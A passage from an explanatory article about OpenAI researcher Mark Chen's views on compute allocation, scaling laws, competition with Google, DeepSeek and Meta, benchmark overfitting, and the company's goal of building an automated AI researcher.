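3. Each group now has 42 equally likely outcomes, so assign one from each group to every final number.

Each final number has probability (1/41) × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7), which is exactly 1/42. One call is never enough, because each of its results has a probability of at least 1/41. Chen said in December 2025 that models came close to the best solution but that he had not seen one find it. The test is small, but it shows that a model could do very well in programming contests and still fail to find a short trick.

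### Chen on compute

Part of Chen's job is deciding who gets compute. He told Core Memory that every month or two he and Pachocki ranked about 300 projects in a spreadsheet, covering the work of a research staff of about 500. By June 2026 he was describing a more concentrated approach in which OpenAI gave large amounts of compute to three to five main bets in each research group, and managers also got a flexible pool to allocate as they liked.

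Chen said that OpenAI used more compute on exploratory research than on training the model it eventually released. Weil had not listed exploration among the reasons for building Stargate. Chen's statement also bears on the argument over DeepSeek's $5.5 million, because if exploration costs more than the final training run, that run is less than half of their combined cost. Chen gave no figures, though, and DeepSeek may have spent its money differently.

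Chen also rejected the idea that pretraining had reached its limit. He told Latent Space that scaling laws had held for almost ten orders of magnitude and that he saw no reason for them to stop. A common form of scaling law is *L* = *a* × *C*^(−*b*), where *L* is a model's prediction error, *C* is its training compute, and *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* were 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the error by about 11%.

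As evidence, he said that people had often declared some bottleneck final, and that researchers had always got past it with better engineering or a new idea. This argument from experience is reasonable, but it means the trend depends on researchers continuing to find such solutions.

The other difficulty is cost. Each 11% improvement takes ten times as much compute as the last, so the next step could become unaffordable even if the formula keeps holding. At constant prices, ten times Stargate would cost $5 trillion. Cheaper chips and better algorithms reduce that bill, but Chen's claim that the law will hold doesn't establish whether the next step is worth the investment.

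In December 2025 Chen told Core Memory that OpenAI had spent the past half year "supercharging" its pretraining and "building that muscle". This suggests that pretraining had received less attention than he wanted for at least part of the year, despite his promise in January.

### Chen on competitors

Google released Gemini 3 a few days before the Core Memory interview. Chen called it "a pretty good model" and said OpenAI already had internal models at the same level, which it would release soon, with better ones to follow. Outsiders could not check the claim about internal models at the time. Chen had reacted similarly to R1.

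He also argued against paying too much attention to competitors. He said a company can always release a small update that puts it ahead for a few weeks or months, but finding the next major method matters far more because whoever finds it gets to explore everything around it first. His example was reasoning, though it is an imperfect one, since the o1 preview's lead over R1 lasted 130 days by Raschka's measure.

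Chen said Meta had tried to recruit half of his direct reports before it hired anyone from OpenAI, and that all of them had declined. He also claimed that Zuckerberg had personally delivered soup to people Meta was trying to recruit, and admitted that he had since delivered soup to Meta's staff himself. Chen was responsible for keeping OpenAI's researchers, so he had an interest in describing Meta's campaign as mostly a failure.

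Chen was more willing to criticise the whole industry over benchmarks. He told Latent Space that developers could overtrain on problems resembling a test, which he called "benchmaxing", and that the field was in an "evals crisis" because models had reached the top of the best-known tests. OpenAI responded by keeping the people who write its tests separate from the people who improve its models. If he is right, small differences on public tests, such as the two points between Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, are weak evidence of who is ahead.

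### The automated researcher

In the a16z interview, Chen and Pachocki said the main target of OpenAI's research was "an automated researcher", a system that discovers new ideas. They wanted it to automate their own work on machine learning and to advance other sciences. They proposed to measure improvement by how long a model could reason and make progress on its own, which they put at roughly one to five hours.

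Long tasks are hard because errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes 100 steps only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. The pair argued that reasoning also helps because a model that notices a failed approach can try another.

In October 2025, Altman set a goal of having an AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Reddit user who asked about a system better than OpenAI's own researchers had imagined it in 2030, so the company was now aiming for something similar about two years sooner.

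In June 2026 Chen told Latent Space that models were approaching the point where they could "do self-sustained research", and that little time was left for big new bets before then. He was pretty sure the ideas OpenAI was trying would work, but he would not say how many breakthroughs it still needed.

The available evidence is more modest. In April 2025, OpenAI judged that o3 was below its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Eighteen months later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although Google was automating parts of the work with humans still involved. Artificial Analysis had given that model the same score as GPT-6 Astra. Google's finding is consistent with OpenAI having an AI intern by then, since an intern does parts of a project under supervision. The 2028 target, however, requires a system that can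 do the whole job.
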